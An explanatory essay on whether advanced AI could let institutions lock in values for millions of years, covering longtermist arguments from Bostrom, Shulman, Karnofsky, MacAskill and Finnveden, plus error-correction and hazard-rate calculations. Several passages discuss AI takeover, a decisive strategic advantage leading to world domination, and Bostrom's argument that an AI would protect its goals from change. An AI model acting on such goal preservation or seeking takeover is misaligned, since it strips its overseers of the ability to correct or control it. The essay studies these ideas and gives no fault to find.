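# Whether Advanced AI Makes the Long-Run Future Easier to Influence

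## What a trajectory change is and why AI might make one last

A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that civilisation survives. The idea comes from longtermism, a view in moral philosophy that gives great weight to how present choices affect people thousands or millions of years from now. Longtermists have mostly concentrated on preventing human extinction, partly because they doubted that the effects of anything less final could last that long. Some now argue that advanced AI removes the reason for this doubt, because institutions run by AI might keep the same rules or values for as long as civilisation lasts. If so, the people who first shape those institutions would have a rare influence on the distant future.

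*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, uses an example to distinguish a trajectory change from the prevention of extinction. In the example, small terrorist groups have gained bioweapons that could kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to zero. But the new government also entrenches authoritarian control and reduces moral and cultural diversity, which lowers the value of civilisation by 5% at every later time. This 5% loss is a trajectory change because it alters how good the future is, whereas the lower extinction risk makes it more likely that there is a future at all.

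The paper turns the distinction into a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become), and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. Let x mark the action and b a baseline in which the actor wastes the opportunity. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, the action gains

$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

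where the left-hand term is the gain from survival and the right-hand term the gain from a better trajectory. With K_b set at 1 and no other dangers, the world government scores 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. It is the safer choice and still the worse one.

Permanent tyranny counts as both an existential catastrophe and a trajectory change. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) lists "unrecoverable dystopia" among existential catastrophes, but civilisation survives in a dystopia, so entering one also changes its trajectory.

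How much is at stake depends on how far the default future falls short of the best feasible one. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) uses numbers close to his own views. He assumes an 80% chance of getting through this century without losing nearly everything, and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one if we do. Removing all the risk would add 20 percentage points to the chance of that future, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as feasible would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. Nobody can completely solve either problem, and the ratio compares only the potential gains, not how hard they would be to achieve.

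### Washing out

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents history as a curve of value over time and measures the worth of a change by the area between the old curve and the new one. Even a slight change can enclose an enormous area if it lasts a million years, but most changes seem to fade within a century and enclose very little. An action's effects "wash out" when they fade until the distant future is no different in expectation.

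In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state the hypothesis in terms of expected value. On this version, the expected difference between one available action and another shrinks fast enough over time that near-term effects usually decide which action is best. They specify expected value because a trivial act today probably does alter the distant future, by changing who meets whom and which children are born. Those changes need not fade, but nobody can foresee whether they will be for better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the hypothesis is true of some decisions but deny that it is true of the choices society faces now.

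Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models the process with an altruist who receives forecasts of how much good a project will do at each future date. Forecasts for later dates are noisier. The altruist initially expects any given action to make no difference, and so shrinks each forecast towards zero, with noisier forecasts shrunk more. With normal distributions, each forecast gets a weight of v/(v + n), where v is the variance of the altruist's initial expectations and n is the variance of the noise. The weight is one half when the two variances are equal, and one hundredth when n is 99 times v. If noise grows quickly enough, even a project that appears to do good forever has a finite expected value, which may be lower than that of a project with quick results.

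Other people add to the difficulty. Successors may amend a reform, rivals may conquer the country that adopted it, or someone else may have been going to make the same reform twenty years later anyway. Small risks also compound. An arrangement with a 99% chance of surviving each century has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a hundred thousand years. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) uses this kind of compounding to argue that even an action justifiably called promising has a negligible chance of doing good a billion years from now.

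Greaves and MacAskill respond by describing actions whose effects would not wash out. They define a persistent state as one that the world, once in it, will probably stay in for an extremely long time. Suppose the world is not yet in such a state but might soon settle into one of two or more that differ in value. An action that shifts the odds towards a better state then has effects that last as long as that state does. Webb's model does not fit this case, because a world that has settled is no harder to predict in the far future than in the near future.

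Extinction is the obvious persistent state, and many sceptics treat it as the only one. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also from Forethought, challenges this view. If humans died out but most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. On those guesses, preventing extinction mostly affects who occupies the region, and if the replacements would be as good as humans, the value of preventing it falls by roughly 75%. AI takeover is a harder case for the sceptic because an AI that disempowered humanity would probably go on to build its own civilisation. The long-run objection to takeover must then be that this civilisation would be worse, and nobody can make that objection while thinking it hopeless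 to influence the quality of a surviving civilisation.

### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Writers usually call the passage into a persistent state "lock-in", but they disagree about what the word should mean. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines it by uncertainty. Before a lock-in event, there is notable uncertainty about how some important feature of the world will turn out in the long run; afterwards, far fewer outcomes remain likely. This uncertainty is that of a hypothetical observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations and treats only effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather, as chance. Extinction would count as lock-in, and so would the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions, if it made global coordination permanently impossible. The paper is mainly concerned with the lock-in of values, after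 which every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set than before and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

Ord used a different test in *The Precipice*, under which lock-in happens when key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues reject this test because its result depends on which people or machines count as having the option to make a change.

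Suppose a small group of rulers controls the whole world and could free the press by giving an order, but never will. Under Ord's test, whether censorship is locked in depends on whose options count, since change is impossible for the subjects and easy for the rulers. The question is even harder to settle if the rulers are AI systems built to dislike the change, because it is unclear what it would mean for them to be able to choose it. The uncertainty test is simpler to apply. Under it, censorship is locked in if the fate of the press was open before the group took power and a well-informed observer would now confidently predict censorship.

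MacAskill regards rulers like these as a central case, and they are one reason he finds "lock-in" an awkward term, since it suggests a trap that nobody can leave. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", which covers any effect that could easily not have happened, lasts in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. The rulers' censorship meets all three conditions. An event might also meet them even if nothing stays fixed afterwards. Suppose either the United States or China becomes the dominant power once AI far exceeds human ability. The winner's system of government might change beyond recognition over the following millennia, yet which country won could still affect how good the far future is. MacAskill grants that the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* is nearly equivalent, since no sharp line separates a lock-in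 event from a large amount of path-dependence.

Writers have not settled on a term. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on how lock-in might happen, acknowledges that MacAskill's term may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because it is easier to communicate. Neither term implies that the result is good or bad. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition does not distinguish a person who rashly fixes a first guess about the ideal society from a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind.

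### The argument in five steps

The argument that AI could have lasting effects relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It also relies on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Researchers have not solved this problem. MacAskill's Forethought essay gives the example of a single dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent. Nick Bostrom calls a world order with one decision-maker at the top a "singleton". The dominant power aligns an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, gives it authority over automated police and armed forces, and stores copies of it in many places. As the working AI systems learn and change, the power reloads the original AGI to check whether they have strayed. Human founders have had no such means of preserving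 a constitution. They die, their successors have their own views, and their soldiers can mutiny.

From there to the conclusion that people today can improve the distant future takes five steps:

1. AGI makes it feasible to build institutions that pursue chosen goals for millions of years or longer.
2. Someone will want to build such an institution and will have the power to do so.
3. What the institution will pursue is still undecided.
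4. People acting before it exists can shift what it will pursue.
5. Those people can tell which shifts would be improvements.

Step 1 concerns feasibility, meaning what well-resourced actors could do if they tried. Tractability, meaning how much good extra effort would do now, enters only with steps 4 and 5. *AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about feasibility, so a reader could accept every claim in it and still conclude that there is nothing useful to do. Finnveden and colleagues allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goals its founders could not later change. The conclusion also requires all five steps, so someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the whole argument about a one-in-three chance.

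Evidence on whether lasting institutions are feasible comes from engineering (how reliably computers can preserve information), theory (whether a mind that keeps learning can keep its goals) and experiment (how stable the goals of existing AI systems are). Finnveden and colleagues are confident that information can be preserved and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less sure that AI can be aligned and that gradual change in its values can be prevented. If alignment fails and companies keep building more capable systems anyway, the likely result is rule by AI systems with goals nobody intended, rather than a return to ordinary politics.

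There is good historical evidence that people want to build such institutions, since rulers have often tried to make their power or creed permanent. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a dissenting Christian sect, killed about 200,000 people in southern France in the early thirteenth century, and the sect was gone from Europe by 1350. These attempts don't show that rulers can achieve permanence, and Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" lasted only twelve years. MacAskill argues that a government wouldn't need permanence at the outset. If it were secure for ten years, it could use that time to become secure for twenty more, and then use those twenty to gain another forty. Whether rivals would let that happen is a question for political analysis, and past regimes are an uncertain guide to the answer.

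Step 3 fails if the outcome is already determined. Evolutionary competition might push every civilisation towards whatever reproduces fastest, or moral reflection might lead all of them to the same goal. The evidence on this is mostly philosophical. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers the example of a single immortal dictator who faces no competition and may never learn what is right, or may learn it and not care. The example is a persuasive argument that convergence isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show how likely convergence is in a world without dictators. Overall, MacAskill guesses that the expected variance in the future's value will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

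Historical cases and estimates of influence bear on whether anyone can shift the content beforehand. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have done so, if the United States leads in advanced AI and builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas. But they weren't aiming to do this, so their success would be weak evidence that people can do it deliberately. In *Better Futures* he says that if the case for this work fails, it probably fails on tractability. He estimates that improving surviving futures is 10 to 100 times less tractable than preventing catastrophe, and calls this his least certain number. Many of the obvious measures need regulation, often international, whereas a single foundation or company can stockpile protective equipment or fund alignment research on its own. Some of the problems will also arise only after AI systems are doing much of the thinking,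 which could make early work irrelevant.

Schwitzgebel's most forceful objection is that improvements are hard to tell from mistakes, since doing so takes both forecasting and moral judgement. He offers a deliberately casual calculation in which human extinction is good for dolphins. Suppose a planet with thriving humans and other species is worth X a year, one with other species alone X/100, and one ruined by a human catastrophe X/200. If humanity will almost inevitably destroy itself within 10,000 years, then dying out peacefully now yields about 10 million X over a billion years, against about 5 million X for carrying on. Schwitzgebel does not recommend extinction, but he thinks such stories are easy to invent and that people believe the ones that please them. Durable AI-run institutions would weaken his separate argument from compounding odds, because an effect's chance of surviving each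 century could stay close to one. They would not make improvements easier to tell from mistakes, and they would make a wrong guess much harder to undo.

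## How the argument developed, from the singleton hypothesis to 2026

The earliest texts on lasting influence through AI are scenario arguments, which describe a way the future could go and give reasons for thinking it possible or likely, with no experiments and few numbers. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, wrote several of them. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), he asked whether all civilisations roughly like humanity's end up in the same condition. If they do, nobody can change the world in the long run. His alternative was that there are a few "tracks", courses of development that a civilisation is unlikely to leave once on one.

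He illustrated this with a story he called somewhat ludicrous. Every civilisation like humanity's produces one of two religions, A or B, with about equal probability. Its followers are so zealous that the religion comes to dominate their culture. It uses drugs and brain implants to keep members and win converts, and gets better at both as it gains power. Eventually it controls the Earth and starts filling space with devotional machinery. Anyone who knew which religion had arisen could predict the far future.

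The argument behind the story was that technology gives people more power to get what they want and, eventually, to choose what they want. The long-run future then depends on the highest-level desires of whoever is powerful when those technologies arrive. If powerful agents have only a few such desires, civilisation has only a few possible long-run outcomes. Bostrom offered this as fragments of a case that would need a whole book, and the premise that there are only a few such desires was a guess.

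### The singleton hypothesis

By 1998 Bostrom was calling one kind of end point a singleton. In a mailing-list reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on 8 September, Bostrom (1998) defined it as "a power which does not face any external competition". His singleton thesis was that a permanent one would form in the "non-distant future". He gave no argument for this in the message, but linked to a paper that he described as very unfinished. In November he was still looking for a good definition. He told the list that a singleton could contain many independent minds and could have any of a large number of goals. He also gave a reason to care which goals it had, saying that several paths might be possible after the "singularity", a hypothetical burst of runaway technological change, and that human choices beforehand might decide between them.

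Later writers use the definition in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a short note that a philosophy journal published in 2006. A singleton has a single decision-making agency at the top, whose powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies existed within reach of Earth.

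A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human), or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. A population whose members had all come to hold the same basic values would also count. So would a moral code that required its followers to favour one another, if this put anyone who didn't join at a disadvantage. Bostrom grouped these together because all could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

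The singleton hypothesis is that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and Bostrom thought it more likely true than not. Because the definition of a singleton is broad, the hypothesis is easier to believe but less informative. Either a dictator's conquest or universal agreement after long reflection would confirm it. Early events might completely determine the long-run future if a singleton formed by conquest, but might have no effect on it if one formed by such an agreement.

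Bostrom added that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. This is more cautious than the 1998 thesis, which included permanence in its prediction. It is also partly true by definition, because an agency that can no longer prevent threats to its supremacy is no longer a singleton. The claim that a real institution could keep this ability for a very long time needed an argument, but the note offers only the list of technologies. Even a perpetually stable singleton could also change its aims. If it did so every century for a million years, its founders' aims would lose their influence even though their institution had survived.

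### Testing the trend from bands to states

Bostrom's historical evidence for the hypothesis was a trend toward larger political units. People lived first in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added regional alliances and international institutions. If the trend continues, it ends with one organisation for the whole world.

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, accepts that the top level of organisation has risen, and sees the same pattern in biology, from single cells to multicellular organisms to social animals. This trend suggests that a singleton will eventually form. But Assadi also observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, which suggests the opposite.

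One reply is that the absence of a world government tells us little, because such a government has not been technologically feasible for very long. An empire that needed months to send an order to its borders could not have run the planet. But this reply also weakens the argument from the trend, since it leaves only a century or two in which a world government could have formed. The record of that period is mixed. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. International bodies have also multiplied, but Assadi points out that they generally cannot use force against a state that defies them. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that it believes is building weapons, but this is far less power than Bostrom's definition requires.

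Even a reliable trend towards a world government would be weak evidence that such a government would last. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a government that lasted a million years would rule for only a thousandth of that time. Competition may also have caused much of the growth in the scale of societies. Assadi's main example is agriculture, which spread because farming societies supported more people and tended to win fights over land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. If competition made societies grow, it would end once only one society remained, so past growth is a poor guide to whether that society would hold together.

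Bostrom also argued that one agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and use it to stop others from catching up, which is a better argument than the trend. The industrial revolution is a partial precedent. By Assadi's figures, it took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might take a country that starts at 15% to about 95%. The acceleration might instead reach many countries at nearly the same time and leave the balance of power much as it was.

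### Loyal copies and patient capital

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed a way for a ruler to find servants who stay loyal for ever, which Bostrom's note had not explained. An emulation is software that mimics a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. A government could test one emulation's loyalties exhaustively, save its state, and staff its army, police and bureaucracy with copies. It would delete each copy after a short period of work, before experience could change its values, and start a fresh one from the saved state. There might be one such copy to watch each of the other residents. Shulman thought a government could use this system to ban weapons of mass destruction, uphold a liberal constitution or impose permanent totalitarian rule.

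He also argued that competition would favour minds willing to live this way. An employer could copy a worker at its most alert, use the copy for a task of under an hour and then delete it, which might multiply productivity severalfold. In an unregulated market, new copies would push wages down to the cost of running the hardware, and emulations that refused deletion could not earn enough to exist. The survivors would be "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members readily sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such groups would also be dangerous in war. A superorganism might regard a first strike that destroyed the enemy but killed 90% of its own population as a replaceable loss rather than the disaster ordinary individuals would see, because it could restore its numbers by building more computers.

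Shulman thought that superorganisms could also form a singleton by agreement. Two distrustful states could send joint teams of copies to inspect both sides, and regularly reset the teams so that neither state could use what the teams learned to plan an attack. With enough members, such a treaty would amount to a global singleton.

Shulman called the paper a "very brief sketch", and its argument depends on emulations existing and on some of them accepting deletion. To show that some might, he cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. This is weak evidence of how anyone would behave, but the argument doesn't need many volunteers, since one willing person could be copied a billion times. Learning is a bigger difficulty, because a worker that forgets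 everything each evening is of little use for a job that takes years. Shulman proposed saving a new state once a copy had learned what it needed, but the copy's values could also have shifted by the time each new state was saved.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned from emulated people to machines with goals of their own. In its best-known scenario, one project's AI improves so quickly that it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination, and then forms a singleton. Bostrom also argued that an AI with almost any final goal would have a reason to protect that goal from change, because a later version with a different goal would be less likely to achieve the original one. His 2005 note had lacked this source of stability. The sudden lead was the weak part of the scenario. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk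 arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel said it wasn't clear why anyone should expect such a jump in one system. If AI gets better at one task after another, the first system able to do everything a person can will appear in a world already full of very capable systems. Garfinkel supported more work on AI safety, but he thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the money and careers already committed to them.

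In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano (2014) described how influence could last without a singleton. He started from a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls resources today also controls whatever those resources produce. Owners who invest everything keep their share, while those who spend gradually lose theirs. Eventually the most patient owners have nearly everything, and the distribution stops changing.

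History doesn't look like this. Christiano's explanation was that people are the most important resource, and each generation has little control over the values of the next. Most income also goes to labour. If wages make up 70% of world output, someone with 1% of the capital receives only 0.3% of the output, so their share of the world's wealth tends to shrink. When they die, what remains passes to people with different values. AI could reverse each of these effects. If AI systems did all the work, someone who owned 1% of the capital would also own about 1% of the workers and receive about 1% of the income. They could also leave their estate to an AI manager that shared their values and never died.

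Christiano concluded that influence might "crystallize" soon after human-level AI arrives, though he found this only plausible, far from certain. His conclusion assumes that owners can keep their property. He suggested that taxation might not change the distribution of influence, because AI systems could win political representation, and their votes would then match the distribution of their builders' values. But the model leaves out war, and a single successful conquest could wipe out any amount of patient saving.

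Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also allowed that a bad future could become permanent without a ruler. He divided unrecoverable dystopias into those that a small group enforces on everyone else, those that people want because they are mistaken about what is good, and those that nobody wants but that people cannot coordinate to leave. The third kind could persist for lack of a central power, such as the singleton that Bostrom had hoped would solve coordination problems.

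### Karnofsky's weak point

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a series of blog posts arguing that the 21st century could be the most important in history. One of his reasons was that AI able to automate science might lead to "digital people", minds running as software, whose societies could stay stable for billions of years. Later that year, in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky named this claim as one of the two weakest points in the series. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and acknowledged that no in-depth technical report supported it.

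He thought most of the series' argument held even without lock-in. Even if billions of unpredictable years follow the arrival of advanced AI, this could still be humanity's last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. That may justify the series' title, but it isn't enough for a trajectory change, because if later developments stay unpredictable, the effects of shaping that transition could wash out like those of anything else.

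Karnofsky also replied by dividing the possible futures into three. In the first, governments can lock in whatever they choose. In the second, military competition continues and fills the galaxy with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings, a predictable outcome that nobody chose. The third is "true dynamism", in which events stay open, perhaps because someone deliberately prevented the other two. He argued that if all three are possible now and this century determines which one happens, this century matters enormously even if the result is dynamism.

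This is hard to reconcile with another of his arguments. Karnofsky expected that societies opposed to lock-in would keep getting new chances to change their minds, whereas a few years under a government that favoured it might be enough to establish it indefinitely. If the chance of entering a locked-in state is 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 5,000 years is below 1%. Dynamism could last only if something pushed the annual risk close to zero and kept it there, which *AGI and Lock-in* counts as a minimal kind of stabilisation. The calculation assumes that locked-in states are possible and permanent, which was the point in dispute. The economist Robin Hanson had criticised the series for neglecting competition between societies, and Karnofsky conceded that technology seemed less likely to remove this source of change than the others.

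Karnofsky's technical support was a set of informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. In *Value lock-in notes*, dated 25 July, Riedel (2021) used Bostrom's concept of a singleton and wrote that if an AGI singleton exists and its values do not change over time, those values are locked in. By Karnofsky's account, Riedel argued that digital error correction could make a society extremely stable, because computers would keep several copies of anything important and use them to reverse any change. That would protect stored information, but not the values of a mind that keeps learning.

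### From prediction to feasibility

Riedel, Shulman and Lukas Finnveden then wrote the longer treatment that Karnofsky had lacked. They posted *AGI and Lock-in* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 October 2022, and Forethought released its own edition a year later.

Bostrom had predicted that a singleton would form. Finnveden and colleagues instead assumed that most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set up an institution run by AGI and had given it the means to defend itself, and asked how long it could then pursue its goals. Their answer was at least millions of years. Because they assumed the agreement, their argument doesn't depend on the trend from bands to states, and someone who expects the world to stay divided forever can accept all of it.

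Assuming so much cooperation also makes the technical problem easier, as Finnveden explained in an interview with *Future Matters*, a newsletter about longtermism. Solving alignment usually means finding a method that produces AI systems about as capable and cheap as misaligned ones. Otherwise, developers might not use the method, and misaligned rivals might overpower the aligned systems. In Finnveden's scenario there are no such rivals, the institution could later ban them, and no one needs AI much more capable than humans, so slow and expensive alignment methods would be good enough. He said it was "very unclear" whether people would make the investment in reality.

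They discussed likelihood only briefly, but they described a motive that earlier writers had mostly missed. AGI might speed up technological and political change so much that human leaders would live through many upheavals in a single year. Leaders who wanted only to stay safe and in power for their own lifetimes would then need institutions far more stable than today's. Once they had built such institutions, making them last much longer might take little extra effort. Extreme stability could therefore result from ordinary self-interest, although the authors noted that each further increase in stability might get harder to achieve rather than easier.

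### From feasibility to priorities

MacAskill had already begun to use lock-in as a guide to what people should work on. In *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, two months before *AGI and Lock-in*, he devoted a chapter to value lock-in and urged readers to improve both civilisation's chances of survival and the values that guide it.

MacAskill's main historical example was the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period in ancient China when Confucians, Legalists and others competed for influence. The Qin dynasty, which favoured the Legalists, unified the country in 221 BC and tried to suppress the rival schools, but fell within fifteen years. The Han dynasty that followed eventually made Confucianism the official doctrine, and it kept a privileged place for most of the next two thousand years. The case is decent evidence that an open contest between values can end with a long-lived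 winner whose victory was not obvious in advance. But two thousand years is far short of a million, and Confucian teaching changed a great deal over that time, so MacAskill needed AGI to argue that values could last that long.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (August 2025) he addressed the argument to people deciding where to put their effort. If only extinction and AI takeover have lasting effects, a donor who cares about the far future has little reason to fund anything else, but if the distribution of power after AGI also has lasting effects, work on it competes for the same money. This conclusion requires less of AI than the claim in *AGI and Lock-in*, because nothing has to stay fixed. But it also depends on the four later steps of the argument, which a claim about feasibility does not need.

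In January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi challenged Bostrom's "maxipok" rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*. The rule tells people who want to help humanity to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It works well if nearly all futures are either almost worthless or almost as good as possible, because survival then determines most of the future's value. MacAskill and Assadi deny that futures fall so neatly into these two groups, partly because lasting institutions are possible.

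## Calculations of how long an AI-run institution could last

How long an AI-run institution could last depends on how often something would destroy it or change its goals. Engineers can measure how often computers corrupt data and calculate how much redundancy would correct the errors, and astronomers and geologists can roughly estimate how often global disasters strike. Nobody has a comparable figure for rebellion, or for the chance that an AI's values shift as it learns.

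### Storing values as minds

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution with AGI could preserve its founders' views in more detail than writing allows, by storing a whole mind and consulting it. The people who wrote the Bible still influence others because they wrote their views down, but they did not record enough detail for anyone to know what they would have thought of a dilemma that a new technology creates. The stored mind might be an emulation of a founder's brain, or a newly designed AI that had spent a long time with the founders, learning how they wanted a rule such as "preserve democracy" to apply in awkward cases. Such an AI could hold enough data about the founders to predict their answers to questions they had never considered. When a hard case came up, the institution would start the mind from its saved state, describe the case and ask for a ruling.

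Finnveden and colleagues think this would work for many goals, from a ban on certain weapons to reverence for a particular religion. It would not work for every goal, since some people's values forbid fixing the future in place. A stored mind is a very large file, and a small error in it might alter the mind's judgements without anyone noticing, so the institution would need to keep the file unchanged.

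### Error correction

The simplest protection is to keep several copies and take a majority vote. Suppose each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1% chance of being wrong when a computer checks it, and the copies fail independently. With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three must be wrong at once, and the probability is about 0.001%. With seven it is about 0.00003%. Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate by a factor of about 30, so the risk falls exponentially while the cost rises only in a straight line.

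The computer must also repeat the vote often, each time overwriting the copies that disagree with the majority. If each copy had a 1% chance of flipping every year and nobody checked them for two centuries, each would be almost as likely to be wrong as right, and voting would be useless.

Real error rates per bit are far lower than 1%, but a mind would contain a great many bits. Suppose it takes up a petabyte (8 million billion bits), and each bit has a 1 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. A single copy would pick up about 80,000 errors a day. Three copies, corrected by a daily majority vote, would let through about one error every 1,100 years. With five copies, the chance of even one wrong bit in a billion years would be about 1 in 34,000. The institution would need this much redundancy only for a few crucial minds, so it could easily provide it. But somebody would have to keep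 supplying electricity and replacing worn-out hardware, so the calculation assumes a working economy and would not apply to an unattended archive.

Repetition is also the crudest method. The noisy-channel theorem, a basic result in information theory, implies that better codes can make errors in a long message as rare as desired while lengthening the message by only a constant factor. All of these methods need digital data. A digital circuit can restore a voltage of 0.9 to 1 because only 0 and 1 are allowed, but in an analogue device 0.9 might be the correct value. Finnveden and colleagues don't consider this much of an obstacle, since almost all AI systems already run on discrete numbers and a digital computer can simulate an analogue one as precisely as necessary.

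Thinking is harder to protect than storage, because an error in one step feeds into the next. To correct errors before they spread, the institution can break a computation into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware, and pass only the most common output to the next part. If the computation has w operations, the number of times each one must be repeated grows in proportion to log w, so the total is about w log w operations instead of w. This overhead is modest even for huge computations, since going from 10¹⁵ operations to 10³⁰ only doubles the number of repetitions per operation.

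The mathematician John von Neumann argued for this result in 1952. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, credit Dobrushin and Ortyukov with making it rigorous. The components that correct errors can fail too, so the method works only if each component's error rate is below a threshold. Von Neumann's design, which used three-way votes, had a threshold of about 0.73%. Tan and colleagues report that later designs using three-way votes raised it to one in six. Ordinary computer hardware has an error rate far below both thresholds.

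### Copies in many places

All of these results assume that errors are independent. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) includes this condition in its statement of von Neumann's threshold. Another common simplification is that a component is equally likely to fail whatever its input, which *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) describes as "unrealistic in many situations". A design fault in a chip breaks both assumptions, because every chip of that design gives the same wrong answer to the same input, so the vote is unanimous but wrong. A reasoning mistake that every copy of a mind would make has the same effect.

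*AGI and Lock-in* treats independence as a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for larger events. A meteor that hits a computer destroys all its bits together, and no error-correcting code can recover them. Shared causes like this quickly become the main risk. Suppose five copies are kept in one building, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the building has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed by fire. The fire is then about a hundred times as likely as the independent failure of three or more copies, which would defeat a majority vote, and adding a hundred more copies to the same building would barely reduce the total risk.

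Spreading the copies around the world protects them against the loss of any one site. The loss of a data centre is also easy to notice, unlike a flipped bit, so the operators don't need a majority of the sites to survive and can rebuild from any one. If each of five sites had an independent 1% chance of destruction every month and the operators always rebuilt within the month, the chance of losing all five at once in a million years would be about 0.1%. An institution could protect its working AI systems, tools and supplies in the same way, and only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy everything at once.

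Copying protects much less against an attack on the software, because identical copies have identical weaknesses. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need. In a highly centralised world, a hack might do worldwide damage that it could not do in a more divided one.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson (2022) raises a different objection to the idea that software keeps its values because it never dies. He observes that software is immortal and yet "consistently rots". Even if the file itself is perfect, the machines and programs around it change until it no longer works, and people then alter it to make it work again. Error correction can't prevent this because the file has no errors. An institution could simulate the old hardware on new machines, or refuse to change its hardware at all. But it would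 still have to explain to the stored mind a world that its designers never saw, and what the mind learned might change its values.

### From yearly risk to lifespan

The hazard rate is the chance per year that an arrangement ends, given that it has lasted so far. If the rate stays at h, the chance of lasting T years is

$$(1-h)^T \approx e^{-hT}$$

An institution has an even chance of lasting a million years if its hazard rate, the chance that it ends in a given year, is about 7 in 10 million. For a 90% chance, the rate must be about 1 in 10 million. For a billion years, both rates must be a thousand times lower. A government with an even chance of lasting a century has a hazard rate of about 0.7% a year, which is ten thousand times too high for an even chance of lasting a million years.

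When several independent dangers are small, their hazard rates roughly add up, so the largest one matters most. Seven copies of the data that each fail 1% of the time, with a vote among them every year, give a storage hazard of about 3 in 10 million per year, which is low enough for a million years. But if the institution also faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful rebellion each year, it would have only an even chance of lasting 700 years, and perfect storage would make no noticeable difference. The storage argument therefore makes a strong case that data corruption won't end an AI-run institution, but it doesn't establish how long the institution would last.

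Nobody could confirm such low rates by waiting to see what happened. If an institution ran for a thousand years without failing, an observer could be 95% confident only that its hazard rate had been below about 0.3% a year. Ruling out rates above 7 in 10 million a year with the same confidence would take more than 4 million years without a failure. Any earlier confidence would have to come from understanding each possible cause of failure and believing that none had been missed.

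### Disasters, the end of the Earth and aliens

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse this century, or about 1 in a million per year. If that rate continued, humanity would have about a 37% chance of avoiding both for a million years.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI civilisation would be much harder to destroy than a human one. It would be immune to biological pandemics. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people worldwide mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun for years, which kills plants and the animals that eat them. AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy during those years. Even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit the Earth in the last 100 million years, did most of its global damage through the atmosphere. Much larger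 asteroids could melt the planet's surface, but they are far rarer, and future technology could probably deflect them. If these advantages cut the risk to a tenth of Ord's figure, the chance of surviving a million years would rise to about 90%.

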